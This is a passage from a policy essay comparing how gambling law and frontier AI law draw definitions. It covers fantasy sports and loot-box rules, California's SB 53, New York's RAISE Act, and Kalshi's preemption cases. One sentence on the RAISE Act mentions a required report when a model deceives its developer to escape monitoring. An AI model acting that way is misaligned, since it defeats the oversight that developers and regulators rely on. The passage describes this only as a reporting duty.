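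A consent button could also be what the legislators wanted. If users read each request and sometimes refuse, they are supervising the software, which is a real change to the product. Usage records could show whether they do this. A user who approves 300 steps in a row, at one second each, is not reviewing them. Pennsylvania's trial court ignored that kind of evidence about the skill machine. An AI statute could avoid this mistake by taking into account how often users refuse requests and how long they take to decide.

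## How industry lobbying shapes the definitions

A company that does not want to redesign its product can ask legislators for a definition that excludes the product. Critics of the AI and gambling statutes say that much of the statutes' wording came from such requests. Legislators usually reply that they were correcting a first draft that covered too much.

It is hard to tell a correction from a concession from outside. Successive drafts show what changed and when, but not why. Lobbying records show how hard a company tried to influence the law, not how far it succeeded. A committee's analysis may give a reason, but only one that legislators were willing to publish. The most useful check is what each change does. A correction should release products that pose little danger, while a concession may also lighten the duties on products that everyone agrees the law is meant to cover.

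### The fantasy sports exemption

In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which bars gambling businesses from accepting most payments for illegal online bets. The big sports leagues supported it and wanted an exception for fantasy sports, which keep fans watching games that don't involve their own team. Congress exempted fantasy contests if the organizers announce the prizes in advance and the results reflect the participants' "relative knowledge and skill" and depend on the statistics of several athletes in more than one real game.

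The exemption for fantasy sports looked like a sensible correction at the time. Most players competed with friends or colleagues over a whole season, often for small stakes, and few people thought office leagues belonged in a law about offshore casinos. Daily contests appeared only later, and Jim Leach, a former congressman and one of the law's main authors, said in 2015 that nobody had foreseen them. Because the exemption didn't mention the length of a contest, companies offering daily contests could still cite it.

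The exemption did not override state law, but that mattered little until the autumn of 2015, when a DraftKings employee won $350,000 on the rival site FanDuel and newspapers asked whether he had used inside information. In October, Nevada's regulator announced that the contests needed a gambling licence. In November, New York's attorney general ordered both companies to stop taking bets from New Yorkers, and in December, Illinois's attorney general concluded that the contests were illegal gambling there too.

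The companies could afford to fight. They had raised $575 million from investors that summer and spent more than $200 million on television advertising during the year. They hired lobbyists in more than thirty states to seek laws declaring their contests games of skill. Disclosure rules differ by state, so there is no reliable total for the cost of the lobbying.

Virginia passed the first full licensing law in March 2016, and seven more states followed that year. In New York, the companies agreed to suspend paid contests while they lobbied, and the legislature legalised the contests within months. New York's law repeats the federal exemption's conditions almost word for word, including the phrase about knowledge and skill. Congress had written that wording to keep season-long leagues out of a payments law, and the states used it to define a lawful business.

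The companies did not win everywhere. They left Idaho in 2016 under an agreement with its attorney general, and Illinois passed no law, so its courts had to settle the question. In return for the label, the companies accepted rules in the new laws, which typically set a minimum age, barred employees from playing and required companies to keep customers' money separate from their own.

Poker players have at least as good a claim to skill as fantasy sports players, but the Poker Players Alliance, partly funded by online poker companies, spent years asking Congress for an exemption and never got one. Lobbying alone was evidently not enough. Fantasy sports also had the leagues' support and a product that most voters did not think of as gambling.

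### Labels instead of gambling law

Video game companies wanted to keep loot boxes out of gambling law and offered their own rules instead. In 2018, the industry-run American ratings board introduced a label for games with in-game purchases. Until 2020, the label did not indicate whether the purchases were random. In December 2017, Apple had begun requiring games in its store to disclose loot box odds, and in 2019 Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo promised to require the same on their consoles.

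Britain accepted industry self-regulation rather than widen the legal definition of gambling. A House of Commons committee recommended in 2019 that the government bring loot boxes under gambling law, and a House of Lords committee agreed the next year. In July 2022 the government declined. It had found an association between loot boxes and gambling problems, but no proof that one caused the other, and it worried about the side effects of a wider definition. It asked the industry for better protection and said it would consider legislation if the results were poor. The trade body Ukie published eleven principles a year later and gave companies twelve months to adopt them.

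Leon Xiao, who had measured the effect of Belgium's ban, also measured how well companies kept these promises.

| Promise | Where and when | Share of games with loot boxes that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the odds (Apple's rule) | Top British iPhone games, 2021 | 64 percent |
| Disclose the odds (Chinese law) | Top Chinese iPhone games, 2020 | 96 percent |
| Show a label for random purchases | Popular games on Google Play, 2023 | 29 percent |

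The first two rows are the most informative because they concern nearly the same duty. Compliance was much higher under the legal requirement than under the store's rule, although the two countries differ in other ways and their charts contain different games. The British figure also reflects a lenient count, because Xiao and his colleagues counted a disclosure wherever they found one, and only one British game displayed the odds automatically on the purchase screen. When Xiao and a co-author checked compliance with Ukie's principles after the grace period, fewer than a quarter of the leading iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed them as the principles required.

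Items that players can't cash out fit badly into a law about prizes, and these figures don't show that the British government was wrong about the definition. But the government chose self-regulation on the understanding that companies would carry it out, and most did not. Given Belgium's experience, gambling law would not necessarily have done better without more inspectors.

### How SB 53 changed in eight weeks

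A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes an early version of SB 53 that covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the attorney general could have changed by regulation which developers were covered, but adding poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, would have required a new law. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening small start-ups.

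By September the same committee had a different bill in front of it. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed a dozen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They included these:

- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust the definition, and the Department of Technology would only advise the legislature.
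- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Developers had to report the theft of a model only if it led to death or injury.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.

Some changes did not favour developers. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the September text lowered that to more than 50. The new revenue threshold also came with a second, lighter set of duties for smaller companies. The table shows the effect on three imaginary companies that have each trained a frontier model.

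| Revenue last year | July version, with the committee's threshold | September version |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No duties | Short transparency report and incident reports |
| $300 million | All duties | Short transparency report and incident reports |
| $800 million | All duties | All duties |

The amendment therefore helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million and slightly burdened those below $100 million. Very few developers had trained a model of that size in 2025, so the threshold change may have mattered less than the loss of audits, which affected every large developer.

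The committee's phrase is unusually direct evidence that opposition caused the changes, but it does not show who asked for which change. The San Francisco Public Press requested records of the industry's contacts with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. He did not respond, and legislative officials refused to release the records, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The newspaper also found that Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, had spent $200,000 on lobbying over it, so some of the pressure came from a supporter.

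In a surviving letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They generally welcomed the recent changes but objected to any threshold based on a developer's size. At least by September, the three groups apparently did not want the increase to $500 million, and no public record shows who did.

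### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's bill changed twice, and accounts of it often treat the two rounds of changes as one. The first column below comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as its sponsors introduced it.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | The same | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
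| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No special rule |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Maximum first penalty | 5 percent of computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |

The text that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 contained neither audits nor whistleblower protection, so legislators had dropped both before the governor became involved. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead lists them as removed by the March 2026 amendments. Replacing the penalty of five percent of computing costs with a flat $10 million reduced it only for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing.

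Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign or veto the bill. A New York governor can also agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends the law afterwards. Issie Lapowsky reported in the AI news site Transformer that Hochul's first proposal crossed out the entire text and replaced it with California's.

The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, recovered part of what they had lost. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how developers handle risks, while California requires only a description of how they "approach" them. New York would also get a new oversight office. The sponsors lost the spending threshold and the ban on releasing unsafe models.

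The 72-hour deadline achieves less than it appears to, because the definition of an incident changed. Suppose a developer discovers on Tuesday that a thief has copied a frontier model. Under the June 2025 text, the developer had to tell the state by Friday if the theft was "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so without such harm the deadline never starts.

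The amended law mostly requires developers to report only after somebody has been hurt, which is close to what several critics concluded. But developers must also report a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### The evidence of pressure in New York

Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from the same firm, OpenAI's president and others, attacked Bores during his campaign for Congress. Gounardes told the San Francisco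 Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

Donations are weaker evidence, because both sides made them. Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores and other supporters of the bill also held one, which raised nearly $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect government decisions. Public opinion favoured the bill, and legislators received 79 letters about it, 73 of them in favour.

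Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's. If they are right, the industry did not simply dictate the proposal. The sources disliked the proposal, and their account is more believable because it weakens their own side's usual complaint.

A wish for uniform rules would better explain why New York copied California's text so closely. The San Francisco Public Press estimated that the provisions New York took from California match the original by about 95 percent. With matching rules, a company that operates in both states can prepare one safety framework instead of two, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the agreement because it would reduce "patchwork policy". But California had already narrowed its text to satisfy opponents, so any influence that lobbyists had on that text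 carried over into New York's version.

### Which changes were corrections

Hochul gave her own reason when she signed the bill, writing that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Parts of the June text support her. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which might describe an agent that fixes a second error while repairing the first. The text also required evidence of increased risk, which would have excluded most such cases, but a cautious company could still have filed many pointless reports.

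Other changes in both states look like real corrections. Both laws now exclude a fall in the value of shares from the damage that counts towards a catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer might have had to treat a $1 billion drop in another company's share price as comparable to a mass poisoning. Both also exclude the risk from information already public in much the same form, because a model adds little danger by repeating what people can read in a library book.

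Over-inclusion cannot explain the smaller penalties, the loss of audits in California or the removal of New York's ban on unsafe releases, because none of these changed which models the law covers. They eased the requirements and penalties for the companies the law was always meant to reach, which is what opponents wanted. A legislator could still have supported these changes on the merits. For example, "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a $10 million penalty, and the industry that was supposed to audit AI developers barely existed.

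Dropping New York's distillation rule is harder to defend as a correction. The rule's $5 million minimum already exempted small developers, so deleting the rule exempted only models that cost more than that. Lapowsky's sources said the rule was meant for companies like DeepSeek, and one complained that the deletion "let China off the hook". The best innocent explanation is a wish to match California's law.

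The switch from spending to revenue narrows the law's coverage in some ways and could widen it in others. According to Route Fifty, it releases well-funded developers that have little revenue. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that a revenue threshold could also bring in different companies. The old definition of a frontier model required a training run that cost over $100 million, so the June text would have stopped covering some runs as chips became cheaper. For example, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $139 million with chips at $2 an hour would cost about $70 million at $1 an hour. The amended text covers that run at any price, and a high-revenue developer would owe every duty.

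California's attorney general lost the power to correct the definition, within limits, by broadening or narrowing it. That mostly suits companies that expect to fall outside the definition, although there is a fair democratic case for leaving the decision to the legislature. New York's amendments, by contrast, gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which the June text had not, and require large developers to register and pay for their own supervision. Even if lobbyists wrote these amendments, they may not have got everything they wanted.

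### Lobbying for a wider definition

Companies sometimes want a broad definition, because a business that already carries a legal burden gains if its competitors have to carry it too. Pennsylvania's casinos went to court in 2024 because the state taxed their slot machines but not skill games. California's casino-owning tribes were among the main supporters of the ban on sweepstakes casinos.

A rule that costs every company the same can also protect established ones. Virginia charged fantasy sports companies $50,000 for a licence. A site that keeps 10 percent of entry fees would need $500,000 in entries from Virginians to recover that. DraftKings and FanDuel could easily cover the fee, but it led several small sites to leave the state. New York at first gave temporary permits only to companies that had operated there before the attorney general's order of November 2015, so new competitors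 had to wait.

The trade groups' letter on SB 53 might belong to the same pattern. Their members include some of the largest technology companies, and they wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size", which would have given small developers the same duties as large ones. They may have been trying to burden rivals, or to make the bill unpopular with start-ups so that it would fail. But they may also have been right. The expert group the governor appointed after vetoing the earlier bill had warned that thresholds based on company size could miss small developers with risky models, and the trade groups quoted that warning.

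In its letter of support, by contrast, Anthropic praised the bill for exempting small companies. It said the bill would formalise what it and other leading laboratories already did, and that without the bill they might be tempted to disclose less in order to compete. Such a law requires little change from Anthropic and more from a less open competitor. Disclosure laws are meant to have this effect, but it also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the bill.

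## What happens when two regulators claim the same product

A company that cannot get a definition changed may be able to choose a different regulator. Kalshi runs a prediction market, where people put money on whether something will happen, and most of its business is in sports. It advertises itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", but it lacks the betting licences that states require. In court it describes its products as derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. The federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises derivatives exchanges, so Kalshi argues that federal law overrides state gambling law, which lawyers call preemption.

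### An event contract beside a bet

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Suppose contracts on the home team winning trade at 60 cents. A customer buys 100 of them for $60, and someone who expects the team to lose pays $40 for the other side. Whoever is right collects the combined $100. On most trades in 2025, Kalshi charged a fee of 0.07 × contracts × price × (1 − price), which comes to $1.68 here.

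A sportsbook might offer odds of 1.60 on the same team, so that a $60 bet returns $96 if the team wins.

| | Event contract | Sportsbook bet |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the customer | $61.68 | $60 |
| Payout if the team wins | $100 | $96 |
| Payout if the team loses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chance of winning needed to break even | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| Who sets the price | Buyers and sellers | The bookmaker |
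| Who takes the other side | Another trader | The bookmaker |
| Who supervises the seller | The CFTC | A state gaming regulator |

The two customers run nearly the same risk on the same game, but the contract is easier to sell early. If the team leads at half-time and the price reaches 80 cents, the customer can sell for $80 and keep a profit of $17.20 after fees. Many sportsbooks also let customers cash out, but the bookmaker chooses the price. Kalshi is not always neutral either. As Vladeck (2026) points out in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, it sometimes takes part in the trades it arranges.

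Event contracts can also work as insurance. A bar owner near the stadium could buy contracts that pay out if the team misses the play-offs, to make up for lost sales. But a bet against the team would offset the same loss.

The choice of regulator matters more to the seller than to the customer. New York taxes online sportsbooks' revenue at 51 percent. Most states with legal sports betting set the minimum age at 21, while Kalshi accepts customers at 18. New Jersey restricts betting on college sports and can fine violators up to $100,000. If only the CFTC can regulate Kalshi's contracts, the company doesn't have to follow any of these state rules.

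### From bucket shops to swaps

Americans were arguing about the line between trading and gambling in the nineteenth century. At a bucket shop, customers bet on the price of grain or shares without anyone buying either. The shop copied its prices from an exchange and paid the winners itself. Many states banned bucket shops as gambling, but trading at the Chicago Board of Trade looked similar. Traders there agreed to buy or sell grain at a set price on a later date, and most cancelled the agreement with an opposite one before any grain was delivered.

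In *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co.* (1905), the Board of Trade, a grain exchange, tried to stop a company from using its prices. The company replied that the exchange was an illegal gambling house, because at least three-quarters of the trades in its grain pit ended without a delivery. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for six of the nine justices, ruled for the exchange. He treated cancelling two opposite contracts as a form of delivery, and noted that merchants used such contracts to protect themselves against price changes. Speculation by "competent men", he wrote, was "the self-adjustment of society to the probable". After that ruling, a person could lawfully speculate on a rise in wheat prices on an exchange but not in a bucket shop.

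Congress has regulated futures trading through the exchanges, starting with grain in 1922. In 1974 it created the CFTC and gave the agency exclusive jurisdiction over futures trading on the exchanges the agency licenses. In 2000 Congress stopped requiring the agency to approve each new contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. An exchange now certifies that a contract is lawful and can list it the next business day.

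The disputed words come from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which extended the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction to *swaps*. Companies typically use swaps to exchange risks, for example by trading variable interest payments for fixed ones. But the statutory definition also includes any contract with a payment that depends on an "event or contingency associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

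A special rule in the same Act lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts on subjects such as terrorism, war and "gaming" if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, one of its drafters, told the Senate that contracts on events like the Super Bowl would serve no real commercial purpose, and that the agency needed the power to stop them. Both sides can cite that remark, because she plainly did not want Super Bowl contracts but seems to have expected the CFTC, rather than the states, to deal with them.

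In 2011 the CFTC adopted Regulation 40.11, which on its face bans gaming contracts. Kalshi certified its sports contracts anyway in January 2025, a month after a competitor started selling similar ones. Sports contracts brought in 95 percent of Kalshi's revenue that year. Several states intervened because the CFTC did not.

### The ruling for Kalshi

The first federal appeals court to decide the question sided with the company. In the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), decided on 6 April by two votes to one, Judge David Porter reasoned in three steps:

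1. A contract on a game pays out depending on an event, and the result has financial consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and the teams. The contract is therefore a swap.
2. Kalshi trades it on an exchange that the CFTC has licensed, and Congress gave the agency exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded there.
3. New Jersey's gambling law would stop Kalshi from offering the contract, so it conflicts with the federal law and gives way.

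New Jersey had argued that the event must be "joined or connected" to some financial instrument or measure. Porter answered that Congress wrote only "associated with", which is a weaker requirement. New Jersey also said that the case was about sports gambling, which states have long regulated, but Porter described it more narrowly, as a case about trading on licensed exchanges. Courts had faced a similar choice when they decided whether to classify a loot box or the football video game that contained it, and in both situations the description largely determined the result.

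Judge Jane Roth dissented, although she conceded that on a plain reading the contracts "fit comfortably" within the definition of a swap. JURIST's *US federal court rules platform Kalshi can continue offering sport event contracts* (2026) reports that she stressed how closely Kalshi resembled other betting platforms. Courts presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law in areas states have traditionally controlled, and she thought gambling was one of them. In her view, the federal Act was not comprehensive enough to exclude state rules, and its clauses preserving other regulators' powers confirmed that Congress had left room for those rules. She also considered the contracts "gaming" under the special rule. Morvillo Abramowitz's *A Swap By Any Other Name* quotes her warning that the issue could "radically upend the legal landscape" for gambling.

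Roth and New Jersey also warned that Porter's reading would bring bingo games and ping-pong matches under federal regulation. Porter replied that Kalshi made no such claim, and that Congress had let federal agencies "further define" swaps to deal with far-fetched cases. The agencies had already excluded some consumer transactions in 2012. Porter's answer depends on an agency being willing to narrow the definition, which the CFTC later did.

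The ruling is also less decisive than a final judgment, because it concerned a preliminary injunction. In the Third Circuit, a company seeking one needs only a "reasonable" chance of winning its case, which can be below 50%.

### The rulings for the states

On 28 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, unanimously reached the opposite result. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) that federal law probably did not prevent Nevada from applying its gaming rules to Kalshi's sports contracts.

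His first reason was that the sports contracts were not swaps. He accepted that the definition could cover them if read broadly enough, but thought such a reading too literal. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* explains that he distinguished swaps, which traditionally transfer a risk that somebody already has, from sports contracts, which create a new risk for their buyers. "Calling a sports bet a 'swap' doesn't make it one," he wrote, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Hands States Victory in Prediction Market Jurisdiction Fight*. He added that for more than a decade after 2010 nobody had suggested that the CFTC regulated gambling nationally.

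The distinction between transferring and creating risk is not entirely clear. Speculators with no wheat to protect have always traded wheat futures, and Holmes accepted this in 1905. But farmers and millers also use wheat futures to protect themselves against price changes. Kalshi also sold contracts on the opening song of the Super Bowl half-time show, and it is harder to identify businesses that need protection against that choice.

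Nelson's stronger point is about the consequences of such a broad definition. Dodd-Frank lets ordinary people enter into swaps only on a licensed exchange. If a $60 contract on the home team is a swap because the game affects advertisers, a $60 bet on the same game seems to be one too. Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet* notes that the customers of every legal sportsbook would then have been breaking federal law. Congress probably did not intend a law about banks to make sports betting a federal offence, which is good evidence that it meant the definition to be narrower.

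A strict reader of statutes could still argue that courts should apply the words Congress chose, just as the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the words of its state's definition of a slot machine.

Nelson also relied on Regulation 40.11. According to Freshfields, he reasoned that a company cannot override an express ban by certifying its own contracts as lawful. Judge Kenneth Lee agreed, but wrote separately that the special rule appears to let the CFTC choose whether to ban gaming contracts. He saw no need to resolve that point while Regulation 40.11 banned them. The panel sent Kalshi's election contracts back to the lower court.

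The third decision, *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler*, came on 25 September from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio and Tennessee. The judges unanimously held that Kalshi had not shown its sports contracts to be swaps. They added that even if they were, federal law would not displace the two states' gambling laws. Stempel (2026) reported in *US appeals court rules against Kalshi, says states can regulate prediction markets* that the split made a Supreme Court case more likely.

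A fourth court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled for Maryland on 17 November. The two judges in the majority agreed on the result for different reasons (Tupikova, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*). Kalshi responded that their disagreement "demonstrates there is no unified coherent legal argument against prediction markets" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). But Kalshi has to win on every point to escape state law, so its claim can fail for more than one reason.

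| Appeals court | State | Decision in 2026 | Are the contracts swaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | New Jersey | For Kalshi, 2–1 | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | Nevada | For the state, 3–0 | No |
| Sixth Circuit | Ohio and Tennessee | For the states, 3–0 | No, and state law would apply even if they were |
| Fourth Circuit | Maryland | For the state, 2–1 | The majority judges reasoned differently |

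### The CFTC rewrites the boundary

In October 2026 the CFTC announced two rules on the definition of a swap. The first excluded casino games and sportsbook bets and was to take effect on publication. The second, still a proposal, would state that event contracts on sport, politics, culture and the weather can be swaps.

VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026) explains why the agency treats a bet differently from a contract. A bookmaker sets the price and takes the other side of the bet, whereas traders on an exchange negotiate with each other. Exchanges also use a clearing house, a third party that guarantees payment if one side defaults. The CFTC added that state and tribal authorities had always regulated casino gambling, that nobody in the derivatives industry considered bets to be swaps, and that nothing indicated Congress did.

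These differences are real, but the agency did not base the exclusion on them alone. Under its "Provider Test", it asks whether a state or tribal gaming authority supervises the seller and regulates the transaction as gaming. VitalLaw observes that the rule depends on who supervises the seller and whether the sale takes place on an organised exchange, not on the transaction's economic reality. The bucket-shop cases had drawn a similar line, based on where people traded as well as what they traded.

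The exclusion addresses the practical part of Nelson's objection. People who bet at a licensed sportsbook no longer have to worry that they are trading illegal swaps, even if the literal reading of the definition is right. The exclusion is also consistent with Porter's argument that agencies would narrow the definition where necessary.

It does much less to answer the legal half. The *Nelson* panel treated the absurd result as evidence of what Congress meant in 2010, and an agency cannot change that meaning by removing the result in 2026. The need for an exclusion arguably confirms that the literal reading covers too much. Since *Loper Bright*, courts also need not defer to the agency's reading, and the *Nelson* panel expressly decided that it could interpret "swap" for itself.

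The Provider Test has its own gaps. Two friends who bet $20 on a game have no licensed provider, so they would need another exemption. The test could also be circular. If Nevada succeeds in supervising Kalshi as a gambling business, a state gaming authority will regulate Kalshi's contracts as gaming, which the CFTC treats as one sign that a product is not a swap. The CFTC would then have to rely on the fact that Kalshi runs an exchange.

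Kalshi told the judges in the Ohio and Tennessee cases that the October rules "substantially undermine" their decision. *Sixth Circuit Denies Kalshi Rehearing in Ohio, Tennessee Cases* (Tupikova, 2026) reported on 2 December that the judges refused to rehear the cases and that no judge asked for a vote on the request. Courts refuse most such requests, so this refusal is weak evidence about the rules. But the ruling contained an alternative holding that would stand under any definition of "swap".

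On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule amending Regulation 40.11, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule finalizes the CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Under the proposal, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*, the agency would have to review a contract for 90 days and find it contrary to the public interest before prohibiting it. An exchange could then lawfully sell a gaming contract until the CFTC prohibited it.

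If the final rule keeps that wording, it removes Nelson's second reason, at least for contracts listed after it takes effect. It would also make Lee's question about the CFTC's discretion unavoidable. But it doesn't affect the first reason, and it may give the states a new argument. The June proposal defined "gaming" to include sports event contracts, so the CFTC would be using the same word for them as the states do.

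### The Supreme Court petition

On 2 September, New Jersey asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. According to the docket for *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026), the justices had not decided by the end of November whether to hear it. Kalshi had twice received more time to respond, most recently until 7 December. Ohio and 38 other states, the National Football League, and 145 tribes and tribal organisations have filed briefs. Briefs have also come from Christopher Dodd, the former senator after whom the 2010 Act is partly named, and Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it adopted Regulation 40.11.

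Two associations of gaming regulators told the Supreme Court that federal law shields a Kalshi contract from state law in New Jersey, while the same contract is subject to state law elsewhere (Tupikova (2026), in *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*). In late October, the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

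### Why a regulator might agree

Kalshi's strategy worked for as long as it did because the company and the CFTC both gained from the same classification. Kalshi got one national set of rules instead of fifty and avoided betting taxes. The CFTC gained authority over a fast-growing industry by agreeing that the contracts were swaps, and didn't have to ask Congress. Neither had to persuade the state regulators, who stood to lose that authority. Competitors then had a reason to follow, and DraftKings and FanDuel, which hold state betting licences, launched prediction markets in December 2025.

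American banking had an earlier version of this. Before the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings institutions it supervised, and a lender could change its regulator by changing its type of charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. Congress abolished the office in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also contains the definition of a swap.

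The CFTC has less of a financial motive, because Congress funds it through the annual budget. Nor has it always tried to expand its jurisdiction. In 2023 it blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, and in 2024 it proposed to prohibit contracts on sport as well. It changed course after the change of administration in 2025, and NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) describes the Trump administration as strongly backing the industry. Political leadership therefore explains the timing better than a wish for more jurisdiction does, though that wish may explain why the agency went as far as suing states.

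States also have a financial interest, because they collect taxes from sportsbooks and casinos. Nevada's casino industry joined the case on the state's side. The states' complaint that Kalshi avoids consumer protections can be sincere and still protect licensed businesses from a competitor.

Letting companies choose their regulator can also have benefits. A company with customers in every state can spend a lot complying with fifty sets of rules that differ for no good reason, and a specialist federal agency may detect market manipulation better than a state casino board. The danger is that companies will choose the least demanding regulator, while the public has no say in the choice.

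### Federal preemption and AI

Some advisers already recommend Kalshi's approach to other industries. *The Alchemy Opinion*, published in the newsletter annotationsmk, told companies that could obtain a federal licence to treat Porter's ruling as "Exhibit A" in their dealings with state regulators, and named AI among the fields the ruling would affect.

No federal agency licenses frontier AI models or has exclusive jurisdiction over them, so developers do not yet have anything comparable to Kalshi's exchange licence to cite against California's or New York's frontier AI law. No developer appears to have argued in court that a federal regulator's authority over its models exempts it from either law.

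Federal politicians have tried to displace state AI laws in other ways. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules, and told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides such rules.

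An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The two commissions would need authority from Congress, and their statutes cover AI models less directly than the CFTC's covers swaps. If three appeals courts would not let the CFTC displace gambling law even though it has an express grant of exclusive jurisdiction, an agency with only a general mandate would probably fare worse. Its one advantage would be that states have regulated frontier models for much less time than gambling.

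Congress could create a conflict between federal and state regulators by passing a law that covers "frontier models" and overrides state rules for them. If that law were lenient and used California's computing threshold, a developer just below the threshold might train its model for longer to cross it and avoid every state's rules. Developers could then argue that their models meet the federal definition, much as Kalshi argues that its contracts are "swaps" and therefore exempt from state gambling law. Courts would have to decide how far the definition reached.

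Legislators could reduce that risk by naming the state laws that the federal one replaces, instead of leaving judges to infer them. They could also treat compliance with one law as compliance with another. California's frontier AI law already does this for incident reporting, by letting a state office designate federal rules that satisfy the state requirement.

### Thresholds abroad and agents at home

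A model can be above the EU's threshold and below California's, but this has not caused a contest of this kind because neither government claims that its law excludes the other's. A developer that sells in both places has to meet both sets of rules. It can escape one set only by staying out of that market, which costs far more than relabelling a contract. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld some models from the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

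A company may have more choice of supervisor inside the EU. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can supervise an AI system directly if the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities supervise most other systems. A company that builds an agent could change its supervisor by training its own model instead of licensing one, although the expense makes companies unlikely to do so for that reason alone.

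Sector regulators have overlapping claims to authority over AI agents. An assistant that buys shares for its user comes under securities rules, one that suggests a diagnosis may be a medical device, and one that shops on a large platform would be regulated by the Federal Trade Commission under Senator Warner's draft. These claims mostly apply together because none of the regulators claims exclusive authority, so companies usually complain of having too many regulators.

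If one regulator offered a licence that replaced other regulators' rules, a company selling a general-purpose agent could add a feature that qualified for it, such as trading event contracts, and argue that the licence covered the whole product. Legislators could prevent this by limiting the licence to the feature, so that the CFTC, for example, would supervise the agent's trades but not its shopping.

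## How well the gambling record predicts AI regulation

The history of gambling law is useful to people who write AI law only if it helps them make predictions, and a prediction is of little use unless later events could prove it wrong. Later events could disprove any of the five predictions in this table, although the deadlines are somewhat arbitrary.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Gambling evidence | AI evidence so far | What would count against it |
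|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions will label the same agent differently | Each legislature writes for its own purpose, and each court picks its own unit of classification | Belgium's regulator classed paid FIFA packs as gambling; Dutch and Austrian courts did not | A script that reorders coffee is an agent under the E-SIGN Act but not under California's failed bill | By 2030, most laws with duties for agents share a definition, and courts apply it alike |
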